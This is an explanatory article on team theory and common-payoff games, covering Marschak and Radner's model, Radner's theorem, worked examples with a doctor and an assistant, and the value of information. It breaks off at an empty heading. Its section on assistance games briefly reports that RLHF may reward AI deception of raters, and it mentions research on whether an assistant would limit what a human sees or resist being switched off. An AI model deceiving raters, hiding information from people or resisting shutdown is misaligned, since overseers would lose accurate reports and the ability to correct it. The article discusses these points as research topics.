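# Team theory and common-payoff games: what can go wrong between a principal and an agent who want exactly the same thing

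## What does it mean for a principal and an agent to share one payoff?

Team theory is a branch of economics that studies groups whose members want exactly the same thing but know different facts and act separately. Jacob Marschak began it in the early 1950s, and he and his student Roy Radner published a book on it in 1972. It is related to the better-known theory of principals and agents. A principal relies on an agent to act for them, as a patient relies on a surgeon, shareholders on a manager, or a user on an AI assistant. Most writing about principals and agents concerns problems that arise when the agent wants something the principal does not. Team theory covers the limiting case in which both want exactly the same thing, and a good deal can still go wrong.

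### A doctor and an assistant

In an invented example, a patient has one of two illnesses, A or B. The illness is the *state*, the part of the world that matters and that nobody chooses. The doctor picks a medicine and the assistant, in another room, picks a diet. These choices are their *actions*. Each illness has one right medicine and one right diet. If the medicine and diet both fit the patient's illness, the patient recovers fully, which counts as 10. If both fit the other illness, the patient gets some relief, which counts as 4. If they fit different illnesses, the treatment does nothing, which counts as 0. These numbers are the *payoff*, which is the only thing the doctor and the assistant care about.

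Neither of them knows the state. Based on earlier patients, both put the probability of illness A at 0.6, which is their *prior*. Each then makes a *private observation*. The doctor sees a blood test that is right 80 per cent of the time, the assistant sees a throat swab that is right 75 per cent of the time, and the errors of the two tests are independent. They cannot compare results. The *information structure* is the rule for what each player observes in each state.

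Each of them needs a *decision rule*, which says what to do for each result the test might give. With two results and two actions there are four rules for the doctor and four for the assistant, hence sixteen *joint plans*, each made of one rule for the doctor and one for the assistant. The *expected payoff* of a joint plan is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose each simply follows their own test. Both tests are right with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60, both are wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and they disagree the rest of the time, so the expected payoff is

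0.60 × 10 + 0.05 × 4 + 0.35 × 0 = 6.2.

If both ignore the tests and always treat for illness A, the expected payoff is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6. This is the best of the sixteen plans, so it is the *team optimum*. If they could both see both test results, the best plan would be to treat for B only when both tests point to B, and the expected payoff would be 8.86.

A *best response* is a decision rule that gives a player the highest expected payoff against a particular rule of the other player. A joint plan is a *Nash equilibrium* when each rule is a best response to the other. Always treating for A is an equilibrium because, if the assistant always prepares diet A, a doctor who prescribes medicine B is certain to get 0. The plan in which each follows their own test is also an equilibrium. A doctor whose blood test points to B, and who expects the assistant to follow the swab, can expect about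 5.7 from medicine B and only 2.8 from medicine A. Following the test is also better for the other blood result and for both swab results. So neither player can improve on 6.2 by changing only their own rule, although together they could reach 7.6.

In game theory, a *game* is any situation in which what one person gets also depends on what others do. A *common-payoff game*, or identical-interest game, is one in which every player receives the same payoff in every outcome. A *team* is a group of decision makers who share one payoff but may hold different information. In *Bayesian Potentials and Information Structures*, Ui (2008) describes a team in game-theoretic terms as an identical-interest game with private observations. A team optimum is always a Nash equilibrium, because if one member could do better by changing their own rule, the change would raise everyone's payoff above the maximum,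 which is impossible. The example of the doctor and the assistant shows that a Nash equilibrium is not always a team optimum.

### When two payoffs count as the same

The two payoffs need not be the same number. Suppose the doctor scores the patient's recovery from 0 to 10, while the assistant scores it from 0 to 1,000 and also draws a fixed wage. The assistant's payoff is then *k* times the doctor's plus a constant *c*, with *k* greater than zero. The same is true of their expected payoffs from any joint plan, so they rank all joint plans alike, and nothing they would do or recommend changes.

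Sharing a payoff is a strong requirement, because the principal and the agent must agree about gambles as well as rank the outcomes alike. Suppose the doctor and the assistant both prefer full recovery to partial relief and partial relief to none. Both value full recovery at 10 and no relief at 0, but the doctor values partial relief at 4 and the assistant values it at 8. They must choose between a routine treatment that is sure to bring partial relief and a risky one with an even chance of full recovery or no relief. The risky treatment has an expected value of 5 for both of them, so the doctor prefers the risky treatment and the assistant prefers the routine one. They have a conflict of interest even though they rank the outcomes alike.

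Sharing one payoff is easy to confuse with a weaker condition, having a *potential*. Ui studies games with such a function, which is common to all players. When any one player changes their action, their own payoff changes by a fixed positive multiple of the change in the potential. The players have the same best responses, and therefore the same equilibria, as a team whose payoff is the potential, but their interests can still conflict. In Ui's example, *n* workers equally split the value *v* of what a firm makes, and each bears the private cost of their own effort. Their equilibria are those of a team whose payoff is *v*/*n* minus everybody's costs, but their total payoff is *v* minus everybody's costs. Each worker weighs the full cost of their effort against an *n*th of the benefit, so the group will tend to put in too little effort to maximize that total.

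### The principal-agent problem with the conflict removed

Bourlès (2023), in the lecture notes *Theory of incentives*, describes the field's basic aim as dealing with asymmetric information, particularly when the parties' objectives conflict. The asymmetry takes two forms. With *hidden action*, or moral hazard, the principal cannot see what the agent does. For example, the doctor asks the assistant to check on the patient every two hours through the night, but the assistant would rather sleep. With *hidden information*, or adverse selection, the agent knows something the principal does not. For example, the assistant knows that the laboratory behind the swabs is careless, but has a cousin who owns it. Much of the theory is about the contracts, payments and inspections that limit the damage from these two problems.

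If the assistant has the doctor's payoff, nobody has to watch the night rounds, because the assistant will make as many as the doctor would want. Tiredness may still count, but only if it has the same weight in both payoffs. The assistant also has no motive to protect the laboratory. But the doctor still doesn't know what the assistant knows and isn't in the room when the assistant acts. Ui, following Marschak and Radner, notes that people in an organisation typically control different actions, have different information and have different goals. The members of a team share the same goals but still differ in the other two ways. Getting people who start with goals of their own to act as a team is a separate problem. Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, addressed it by looking for pay rules under which the managers of a conglomerate would behave as if they formed a team.

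### How Marschak came to study teams

Marschak was born in Kiev in 1898 and made his career in Germany, Britain and the United States. From 1943 to 1948 he directed the Cowles Commission, a research centre for mathematical economics then at the University of Chicago. Kenneth Arrow, who worked under him there, recalls in *Jacob Marschak* (1991) that after giving up the directorship Marschak moved quickly into abstract work on uncertainty, particularly on what a piece of information is worth to somebody who will make the best use of it. The limits of communication then led him to study organisations. He presented the idea of a team in French at a conference in Paris in May 1952, and it first appeared in English in 1954. Arrow calls the idea a simplification of game theory.

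In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) explains that the scientific study of organisation is a big task that can only be done step by step, so he starts with "a particularly simple form of organization which we call a team". He says that the new theories of statistical decisions, games and communication stimulated the work, and that the United States Office of Naval Research, especially its logistics branch, encouraged it.

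A second motive came from an old argument about economic planning, to which Marschak contributed his first published paper in 1923. Economists defended decentralised decisions because moving information to one central place takes a lot of resources. Arrow (1982), in *Team Theory and Decentralized Resource Allocation*, points out that they then looked for procedures that would reach exactly the allocation a fully informed centre would have chosen, as if moving information took almost none. Marschak treated communication as scarce. In a team problem the amount of communication is fixed, some facts never reach some members, and the task is to choose everyone's decision rules jointly and in advance to get the best expected result under those limits. Radner (2018) places the theory midway between game theory and the study of one person deciding under uncertainty.

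*Economic Theory of Teams* (Marschak and Radner, 1972) defines a team as "an organization the members of which have only common interests". Levenson (2011) quotes this definition in *The Economic Analysis of Teams* alongside looser ones from other economists. Bengt Holmström, for instance, used the word to mean little more than people whose work is connected, a definition that allows for shirking. Readers who come to team theory from management or labour economics should expect the word to mean something different here. According to Ui, economists made only limited use of the theory for more than a decade, while principal-agent models dominated the economics of organisation, and then returned to it for questions that those models did not seem to answer well.

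### Assistance games

Researchers in artificial intelligence arrived at much the same structure from another direction. An *assistance game* is a common-payoff game between a human and an AI assistant in which only the human knows the parameters of the shared payoff. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Fern and colleagues (2014) and to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2016), who called it cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In the 2025 paper's formal version, a starting situation and the parameters, written θ, are drawn at random from a given distribution. At every step, the human and the assistant each choose an action and receive the same reward, which depends on the situation, the two actions and θ. The situation then changes. Both aim to maximize the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. The human's rule for choosing actions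 may depend on θ, while the assistant's may depend only on what has happened so far.

In Marschak's terms, θ is part of the state, and only one member of the team observes it. The assistant can therefore share a goal it does not know, just as a host can want the guests to have their favourite dish without knowing which dish that is. The host then has a reason to ask, or to watch what they reach for. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), who count team decision theory among the neighbouring fields, study a repeated game of this kind. In each round, the human sees θ and acts, the assistant sees only that action and responds, and both collect the reward.

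Assistance games also have a practical appeal. An AI assistant's training usually finishes with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model towards responses that human raters prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues object that this may reward deception, because raters can be fooled, and that it discourages clarifying questions, because the model aims for a single highly rated answer. In an assistance game the assistant's reward depends on the true θ and not on anyone's opinion of its work, so it gains nothing by fooling the human and may gain by asking. They tested such a game in Minecraft, where the assistant helps to build a house without seeing the plan, which could be any of more than 10^400. Both players gained a point for each block correctly placed or removed and lost a point for each mistake. Working with a simulated human, the assistant cut the human's building actions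 from about 200 to 158 and raised the finished share of the house from 71 to 80 per cent. Real participants also needed fewer actions with its help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

The other use is closer to a thought experiment. If human and assistant share a payoff by assumption, no failure can be blamed on bad goals. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask whether a perfectly aligned assistant would ever limit what the human sees, and others have asked whether it would let the human switch it off. The assumption is a strong one, though. In the Minecraft training runs, the simulator held the plan of the house and could score every block against it. Nobody has such a plan for what a real user wants, so an engineer has to train the system on some substitute. Assistance games model what happens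 once the assistant is aligned in this sense, and they leave open how to align it.

### What identical payoffs do not supply

The doctor and the assistant agree exactly about what they want, and they could still lack five things.

A principal and an agent who share one payoff may still lack a shared convention. If the two illnesses were equally likely, always treating for A and always treating for B would both give an expected payoff of 7, so neither of them could use the payoffs to decide which to pick. Emmons and colleagues note that an assistance game may also have several optimal pairs of policies. The principal and agent may also lack shared information. In the original example, the patient's expected payoff is 7.6 instead of 8.86 because the test results stay in separate rooms.

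Reliable communication with no drawbacks would close that gap, but two parties can share a goal without having it. If comparing results delays treatment enough to harm the patient by more than 1.26, they do better not to compare. A message may also get lost, or mean nothing to the person who receives it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues stress that a human and an assistant with no common language have to learn to communicate by observing each other's actions, which are also supposed to get the work done.

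Finding the best joint plan can also take a lot of computation. Sixteen joint plans are few enough to check by hand. If each test had ten possible results instead of two, each player would have 1,024 decision rules, and there would be more than a million joint plans.

The last is a shared prior. Arrow and Radner both include common beliefs in the definition of a team, alongside common interests. They have to include both because people with the same interests can hold different beliefs. Suppose the assistant trained in a city where illness A was rarer, and so starts with a probability of 0.3 for A where the doctor starts with 0.6. If they must settle on one treatment in advance, the doctor expects 7.6 from always treating for A and 6.4 from always treating for B, while the assistant expects 5.8 and 8.2. They will disagree about the plan even though both want what is best for the patient.

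## How does a team divide decisions when each member knows something different?

The doctor and the assistant each had two possible test results and two possible actions, so there were few enough joint plans to check one by one. Marschak and Radner's more general version of the problem allows any number of members and observations, and actions that can take any value on a scale, such as doses.

### The Marschak-Radner model

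In a team of *n* members, each member *i* makes an observation *y*ᵢ that depends on the state *x*, and acts on it by a decision rule *a*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ). They all receive the shared payoff *u*(*a*, *x*), where *a* is the list of their actions. The team chooses its joint plan in advance to maximize

E[*u*(*a*₁(*y*₁), …, *a*ₙ(*y*ₙ), *x*)],

where E stands for the expected value. The probabilities come from the members' shared prior, which Varaiya (1972), in *Trends in the Theory of Decision-Making in Large Systems*, describes as crucial for the theory.

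Observations can be wrong. Varaiya handles this by including whatever causes the errors in the state, so the state determines what everyone observes. The doctor and the assistant then face eight states, because the illness is A or B, the blood test is right or wrong, and the swab is right or wrong. Their payoff still depends only on the illness and the two treatments.

The difficulty is that *a*ᵢ may depend only on *y*ᵢ. Somebody who saw both tests could pick the best treatment for each pair of results. The doctor has to prescribe the same medicine for a given blood result whatever the swab shows, so the medicine has to be a compromise between the two cases. The blood result is also evidence about the swab, because a blood test that points to B makes illness B more likely, which makes it more likely that the assistant's swab points to B.

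Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, also call a Nash equilibrium in a team a *person-by-person optimum*. No member can improve such a plan by changing only their own part of it. A team optimum meets a stricter condition, because it also can't be improved by several members changing their parts together.

Tossing a coin that everyone can see would not help. If the team used the coin to choose between joint plans, its expected payoff would be an average of those plans' expected payoffs, which cannot be higher than the best of them.

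### Radner's theorem

It is much easier to check each member's rule separately than to compare whole joint plans. In 1962 Radner proved that the easier check is sometimes enough. Ui restates his theorem with these conditions:

- The team is *static*, meaning that no member's action affects what another member observes.
- Actions are numbers, and in almost every state the payoff is a concave and differentiable function of them. *Concave* means that a mixture of two lists of actions, such as the halfway point between them, pays at least the corresponding average of their two payoffs. *Differentiable* means that the payoff has no sudden creases.
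- The expected payoff has a finite upper limit, and it stays finite when members change their rules slightly.

Under these conditions, a joint plan is a team optimum if it satisfies the *first-order condition*, which requires that, whatever a member observes, the expected payoff has a slope of zero in that member's own action. If every action could go a little higher or lower, a person-by-person optimum satisfies this condition, so it must be a team optimum too. If the payoff is strictly concave, there is only one team optimum. The requirement that the payoff stay finite under small changes can be awkward to verify, and in 1982 Krainak and colleagues found a replacement that is sometimes easier to check.

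Suppose some distant joint plan is better than the current one by 10. Because the payoff is concave, moving every rule a hundredth of the way towards that plan must gain at least 0.1, and moving a thousandth of the way must gain at least 0.01, so even a small joint change brings a benefit in proportion to its size. But because the payoff is differentiable, the effect of a small joint change is almost exactly the sum of the effects each member's part would have alone. If none of those parts has an effect in proportion to its size, neither does the joint change, so the distant plan cannot be better.

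The theorem's conclusion can fail when its conditions aren't met. Suppose two people lift a table, each can raise their end by anything from 0 to 1 metre, and the payoff is the height of the lower end. This payoff is concave, but it isn't smooth where the two ends are level. If both ends are at 0.3 metres, neither person can increase the payoff alone, though together they could raise it to 1. The doctor and assistant's problem fails the concavity condition because there is no treatment halfway between medicine A and medicine B. The theorem also doesn't apply as it stands when a team isn't static, for example when an assistant learns about the patient by watching what the doctor does.

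### A worked example with two doses

Suppose the doctor now sets the dose of a painkiller and the assistant sets the dose of a sedative. Let *x*₁ be how far the patient's pain is above or below average, and let *x*₂ be the same for anxiety. They are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, so the average of *x*₁² is 1, the average of *x*₂² is 1 and the average of *x*₁*x*₂ is 0. The actions *a*₁ and *a*₂ are adjustments up or down from the standard doses. The payoff, which is a simple case of the quadratic payoffs Ui studies, is

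*u* = 2(*x*₁*a*₁ + *x*₂*a*₂) − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − 2*q*·*a*₁*a*₂.

The first term rewards doses that fit the patient's needs, and the squares penalize large departures from the standard doses. The last term accounts for the interaction between the drugs. If *q* is positive, raising both doses does more harm than the two increases would separately, perhaps because both drugs slow breathing. Raising one and lowering the other does less harm than the two changes would separately. Let *q* be 0.5.

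The payoff is strictly concave whenever *q* is between −1 and 1, so Radner's theorem applies. Outside that range, its conclusion can fail badly. With *q* = 2 and no observations, leaving both doses alone is a person-by-person optimum, because changing only *a*₁ gives a payoff of −*a*₁². But raising one dose by *t* and lowering the other by *t* gives an expected payoff of 2*t*², which grows without limit as *t* increases.

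With *q* = 0.5, it is enough to find a plan that satisfies the first-order condition. The payoff changes with the doctor's dose at the rate 2*x*₁ − 2*a*₁ − 2*q*·*a*₂. Setting the expected value of that rate to zero, given what the doctor has observed, gives

*a*₁ = E[*x*₁ | *y*₁] − *q*·E[*a*₂ | *y*₁],

where E[… | *y*₁] is an average given the doctor's observation. So the doctor should start from the dose that the pain seems to call for, and subtract *q* times the sedative adjustment they expect from the assistant. The assistant's equation is the same with 1 and 2 exchanged.

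A shortcut saves some work. Multiply the doctor's equation by *a*₁ and the assistant's by *a*₂, take averages, and add them together. The result is that the average of *a*₁² + *a*₂² + 2*q*·*a*₁*a*₂, which is everything the payoff subtracts, equals the average of *x*₁*a*₁ + *x*₂*a*₂. At the optimum, then, the costs use up exactly half of the benefit, and the best expected payoff is

E[*x*₁*a*₁ + *x*₂*a*₂].

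If nobody observes anything, both rules are constants. The equations become *a*₁ = −0.5*a*₂ and *a*₂ = −0.5*a*₁. Their only solution is *a*₁ = *a*₂ = 0, which leaves both doses unchanged and gives an expected payoff of 0.

Now suppose the doctor sees only *x*₁ and the assistant sees only *x*₂. The doctor learns nothing about anxiety, so the doctor's best guess of the sedative adjustment is its average, 0. The doctor therefore sets *a*₁ = *x*₁, and the assistant likewise sets *a*₂ = *x*₂. The expected payoff is the average of *x*₁² + *x*₂², which is 2. Both know that the drugs interact, but each acts as if the other drug did not exist because neither can tell which way to correct for the interaction.

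Suppose the doctor also tells the assistant how much pain the patient is in. The assistant now knows both *x*₁ and *x*₂ and can work out the doctor's dose from the doctor's rule, so *a*₂ = *x*₂ − 0.5*a*₁. The doctor does not know *x*₂, but knows that the assistant will lower the sedative by half of any increase in the painkiller. Putting this into the doctor's equation gives *a*₁ = *x*₁ + 0.25*a*₁, so *a*₁ = (4/3)*x*₁ and *a*₂ = *x*₂ − (2/3)*x*₁. The average of *x*₁*a*₁ is 4/3 and that of *x*₂*a*₂ is 1, so the expected payoff, which is their sum, is 7/3.

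The message changes what both of them do, even though the doctor has learned nothing. If the doctor kept to the old rule *a*₁ = *x*₁ and only the assistant adjusted, the expected payoff would be 2.25, so the message would gain 1/4 instead of 1/3. The rest of the gain comes from the doctor treating pain more strongly, because the assistant will adjust for it. They could also reach the best plan by taking turns to adjust. The doctor's multiple of *x*₁ would go from 1 to 1.25, then to about 1.31, and on towards 4/3. Yüksel and Saldi note that step-by-step methods like this may find the team optimum when the problem is convex, which here means the payoff is concave.

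Finally, suppose each member tells the other what they know. Both equations then hold exactly, and solving them gives *a*₁ = (4/3)(*x*₁ − 0.5*x*₂) and *a*₂ = (4/3)(*x*₂ − 0.5*x*₁). The averages of *x*₁*a*₁ and *x*₂*a*₂ are both 4/3, and the expected payoff is 8/3.

The same steps work for any *q* between −1 and 1. The expected payoff is 2 without messages, 1 + 1/(1 − *q*²) with one message and 2/(1 − *q*²) with two, so each message adds *q*²/(1 − *q*²).

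| Interaction *q* | No messages | One tells the other | Each tells the other | Value of each message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.07 | 2.13 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3.29 | 4.57 | 1.29 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 6.26 | 10.53 | 4.26 |

When *q* is 0, the right sedative dose does not depend on the pain, so the patient gains nothing from the assistant knowing about it. A fact about the state is worth passing on only if it would change what somebody does. The value of telling depends on the square of *q*, so it is the same whether the drugs strengthen each other's benefits or add to each other's harms. As *q* approaches 1, the penalty for raising one dose while lowering the other by the same amount shrinks towards zero. A pair who both know *x*₁ and *x*₂ can then make very large adjustments in opposite directions, and the value of telling grows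 without limit.

### Linear rules and normal distributions

The example used only averages, variances and independence. When observations are noisy or related to each other, the doctor's guesses of *x*₁ and of the assistant's dose could be complicated functions of *y*₁. Radner assumed that the payoff is quadratic and strictly concave, with fixed coefficients on the squares and products of the actions, and that the unknown quantities and the observations are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them follows a bell curve. He showed that the team optimum is then unique and that each member's action is a linear function of what that member observes.

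When variables are jointly normal, the best guess of one given another is a linear function of the other. So if the assistant uses a linear rule, the doctor's best guess of the assistant's dose is linear in the doctor's observation, and so is the doctor's best response. We can therefore look for a plan made only of linear rules by solving for a few coefficients. By Radner's theorem, no non-linear plan does better.

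Suppose both drugs now treat the same pain *x*, so the payoff is 2*x*(*a*₁ + *a*₂) − *a*₁² − *a*₂² − 2*q*·*a*₁*a*₂. Nobody sees *x*, but a pain monitor gives a reading equal to *x* plus an error. Both *x* and the error are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, so the best guess of *x* is half the reading. The hospital can show both team members the same monitor or give each their own, with errors that are independent of each other.

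If they share a reading *y*, each knows the other's dose, and the first-order condition is *a* = *y*/2 − *q*·*a*, so both set *a* = *y*/(2 + 2*q*). The expected payoff is 1/(1 + *q*). If they have separate readings, each one's best guess of the other's reading is half of their own. Suppose each multiplies their reading by *b*. Then *b* = 1/2 − *q*·*b*/2, which gives *b* = 1/(2 + *q*) and an expected payoff of 2/(2 + *q*).

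With *q* = 0.5, the shared monitor is worth 0.67 and separate monitors are worth 0.80. With *q* = −0.5, the shared monitor is worth 2 and separate monitors are worth 1.33. Each member's own reading is equally accurate in all four cases. When the drugs add to each other's harms, both people making the same mistake at once is bad, so independent errors are better. When each drug works better with more of the other, matching the doses matters more, so a shared monitor is better. Ui traces the general result to Jacques Crémer, who showed in 1990 that shared knowledge is better for a team exactly when its members' actions are complements. Ui also extends the result to some organisations whose members have different goals.

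The quadratic case has seen some practical use. Kriebel (1968), in *Quadratic Teams, Information Economics, and Aggregate Planning Decisions*, connected it to planning production and employment, with a numerical example from a paint factory. But four years later Varaiya found only two applied papers on teams that other authors regularly cited, one on airline reservations and one on a sales organisation. He suggested a possible reason was that computing the best rules seemed to take considerably more work for a team than for a single decision maker, so a designer would use a team only where physical or institutional limits ruled out central control. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, John Tsitsiklis and Michael Athans later proved that the general team problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every large case quickly.

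### Can a team know too much?

In the dose example, every extra observation raised the best expected payoff or left it unchanged. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell showed when this must happen for one person deciding alone. He ranked source S at least as high as source T if somebody who sees S could imitate T by leaving out detail or adding random errors, without knowing anything more about the state. For instance, somebody with an exact thermometer can imitate one that shows only "fever" or "no fever". Blackwell proved that S meets this condition exactly when it allows at least as high an expected payoff as T in every decision problem.

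A similar argument works for a team. If every member can recover their old observation from their new one, they can all ignore the extra detail and carry out the old joint plan, so the new best plan must be at least as good. This is why the best expected payoff in the dose example, which rose from 0 to 2, 7/3 and 8/3, could not have fallen.

A team whose members know more in total can still do worse. One person with two pain monitors can always ignore one of them, so two readings are at least as good as one. But the doctor and the assistant with *q* = −0.5 did better with one shared reading than with two separate ones, because the assistant cannot reproduce the doctor's reading from a monitor with its own errors. Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya (2010), in *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests*, extend Blackwell's approach to such games. They rank information structures by the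 highest payoff that each allows, and they note that signals can help players coordinate as well as give them information about the state. Structure S ranks at least as high as T in every common-payoff game only if each player can turn their own signal under S into a signal like the one they would have had under T, without seeing anyone else's signal. The players can coordinate how they do this only through a shared coin toss.

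When interests conflict, a player can do worse by knowing more. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a game in which moving first is an advantage, and seeing the first player's move hurts the second player. Suppose two firms sell the same product at a price of 12 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose at the same time, each produces 4 units and earns 16. If one firm chooses first and the other sees its choice, the first firm produces 6 units, because it knows the other's best response is to produce only 3. The price falls to 3, and the second firm, which has more information than before, earns 9 instead of 16.

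The doctor who passed on the patient's pain level did much the same thing, moving further, from *x*₁ to (4/3)*x*₁, because the assistant would anticipate it and give way. But the doctor and the assistant share the gain. In the market, the second firm would like to commit to ignoring the first firm's output, but once the first firm has produced 6 units, ignoring them would only reduce the second firm's profit further.

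Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003), in *Positive value of information in games*, found a general condition that rules out this kind of loss. The condition is that, with the better information, the players can reach a combination of payoffs that is at least as good for each of them as any other they could reach. Some equilibrium then achieves that combination, and no equilibrium with coarser information gives any player more. Every common-payoff game meets the condition, because the highest shared payoff is best for everybody. The researchers also proved that if a set of possible payoffs contains no such combination, then in some game with those payoffs a player prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more.

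Their guarantee applies to the best equilibrium, but a team may end up in another one. Without tests, the doctor and the assistant could always treat for A, which is worth 7.6, or always treat for B, which is worth 6.4. The tests leave both equilibria in place but add one in which each follows their own test, which is worth only 6.2.

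## Why can players with identical payoffs settle on a worse plan?

When the doctor and the assistant each followed their own test, neither could improve the plan alone, so they could stay at 6.2 although 7.6 was possible. Game theorists call this a *Pareto-dominated equilibrium*, one that is worse for everyone than some other equilibrium of the same game. In a common-payoff game, all players rank the equilibria the same way, so whenever two equilibria have different payoffs, the lower one is dominated. An equilibrium in which players ignore messages because the messages carry no information can also be dominated.

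The team optimum is always an equilibrium too. McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, applied this fact to voting. Condorcet jury theorems give conditions under which voters who want the same verdict but hold different evidence decide better, on average, by voting than any one of them would alone. The simpler versions assume that people vote sincerely, as their own evidence suggests, even if somebody could do better by voting differently. McLennan pointed out that the conclusion holds without that assumption, because the best joint plan is an equilibrium and is at least as good as sincere voting. If the voters are interchangeable, the best of the plans in which they all use the same rule is also an equilibrium. This result is less obvious, because a voter who deviates alone no longer uses the same rule as the others.

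### An old treatment and a new one

Suppose a hospital has long treated an illness with a certain medicine and diet, which together are worth 7 to the patient. A new medicine and a new diet are together worth 10. The old medicine with the new diet, or the new medicine with the old diet, does nothing. The doctor and the assistant both know all this, and they must choose at the same time without talking.

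| | Assistant: new diet | Assistant: old diet |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor: new medicine | 10 | 0 |
| Doctor: old medicine | 0 | 7 |

The new treatment and the old one are both equilibria. A doctor who is certain that the assistant will prepare the old diet gets 7 from the old medicine and 0 from the new one. Both equilibria are *strict*, meaning that anyone who deviates alone does worse.

If the doctor thinks the assistant will switch with probability *p*, the new medicine has an expected payoff of 10*p* and the old diet has an expected payoff of 7(1 − *p*). The new medicine is better when *p* is more than 7/17, or about 41 per cent, so the doctor should switch even if the assistant is somewhat more likely to stay with the old diet. But if they have used the old diet for years, each may well put the other's chance of switching below 41 per cent. Each then has a good reason to stay, and each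 correctly expects the other to stay too.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of how players select an equilibrium compares equilibria in two ways. One equilibrium *payoff-dominates* another if it gives every player more. *Risk dominance* depends on what players lose if they fail to coordinate. In a game with two players, two actions each and two strict equilibria, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one where the product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is larger. If the game looks the same from both players' positions, a player does best by choosing the risk-dominant equilibrium's action when the partner is equally likely to take either action.

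In the hospital, the product is 10 × 10 = 100 for the new treatment and 7 × 7 = 49 for the old one. The new treatment therefore dominates in both senses, and the same is true of the better equilibrium in every common-payoff game of this size with two unequal strict equilibria. Let the better equilibrium pay *a*, the worse one *b*, and the two mismatches *c* and *d*. Because both equilibria are strict, *a* and *b* are both larger than *c* and *d*. A player who deviates alone causes one of the mismatches, so the losses are *a* − *c* and *a* − *d* at the better equilibrium, and *b* − *c* and *b* − *d* at the worse one. Since *a* is larger than *b*,

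(*a* − *c*)(*a* − *d*) > (*b* − *c*)(*b* − *d*).

Risk dominance combines both players' losses, so one player may still need to be very confident that the other will switch. Suppose the old medicine works fairly well with the new diet, so that this mismatch pays 6 instead of 0. The old medicine is now safer for the doctor, who should switch only if the assistant is more than 64 per cent likely to switch. The assistant should switch if the doctor is more than 9 per cent likely to.

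Payoff dominance and risk dominance conflict in the *stag hunt*. *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) traces the game to an example of Rousseau's from 1755. Two hunters each decide whether to go after a stag, which takes both of them, or rabbits, which either can catch alone. Suppose a stag is worth 10 to each hunter, rabbits are worth 7 to whoever catches them, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Hunting the stag payoff-dominates, since each hunter gets 10 rather than 7. But a hunter who switches alone loses 3 if both were hunting the stag and 7 if both were catching rabbits. Rabbits therefore risk-dominate, because the product of the two hunters' losses is 49 for leaving rabbits and 9 for leaving the stag. Each hunter needs to be more than 70 per cent sure that the other will hunt the stag before doing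 the same.

The hunters' payoffs are 10, 7 and 0, as in the hospital example, but when they fail to coordinate, one gets 7 and the other gets nothing. If they agreed to split their catch equally, each would get 3.5 from a mismatch. They would then be a team, and each would need to be only 35 per cent sure that the other would choose the better plan in order to choose it too.

### The climbing game

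When two players have three actions each, the better equilibrium can be the riskier one even if their payoffs are identical. Claus and Boutilier (1998) illustrated this with the climbing game in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*. Both players receive the number in the table. The action names are added here for convenience.

| | First player: top | First player: middle | First player: safe |
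|---|---|---|---|
| Second player: top | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Second player: middle | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Second player: safe | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Both playing top is the team optimum, and both playing middle is a dominated equilibrium. If the second player will choose one of these two actions and there is no safe action, the first player should choose top when the second is more than 47 per cent likely to choose it. Adding the safe action raises this threshold to 77 per cent, because it gives the first player 6 when the second chooses middle, with no danger of losing 30.

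A player with no idea what the partner will do might treat the partner's three actions as equally likely. The first player's average payoffs are then about −6.3 for top, −7.7 for middle and 3.7 for safe, and the safe action is also best for the second player. So they both start with safe and get 5. The second player then switches to middle, because it pays 6 against safe. The first player follows, because middle pays 7 against middle. Neither can then gain by switching alone, so they stay at 7.

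Claus and Boutilier found that simple learning programs took this path. Their programs used Q-learning, in which a learner estimates the reward for each action and, after each round, moves the chosen action's estimate part of the way towards the reward received. The learner favours actions with high estimates but sometimes tries others, less often over time. Two such learners went from safe to middle over about 2,500 rounds and remained there. Claus and Boutilier proved that under suitable conditions such learners settle on an equilibrium, but not that it will be the best one.

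Not knowing the payoffs is only part of the problem. Claus and Boutilier compared learners that record only their own actions and rewards with learners that also record their partner's actions and estimate the payoff of every pair of actions. The second group coordinated only slightly faster. In another of their games, two joint plans are worth 10 and a third is worth 2, but players are penalized if they each aim for a different one of the two best plans. With a penalty of 100, the learners' early trials go so badly that they almost always settle for 2. A learner that tracks its partner may by then have learned that 10 is possible, and still choose the action worth 2 because it expects its partner to do the same.

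One possible remedy is optimism, which Claus and Boutilier tested by having learners judge each action by its payoff if the partner made the best possible reply. With a penalty of 10, this worked badly because two plans tied for best and the learners ignored which one the partner was choosing. Learners reached the best payoff, 10, every time when they weighted this optimistic value by the estimated chance that the partner would make the matching choice. Mixing the optimistic value with the ordinary one also worked every time, with smaller losses during learning. But these were preliminary tests on a small game, and a learner has to accept some losses to find out whether its partner will follow.

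### Experiments with people

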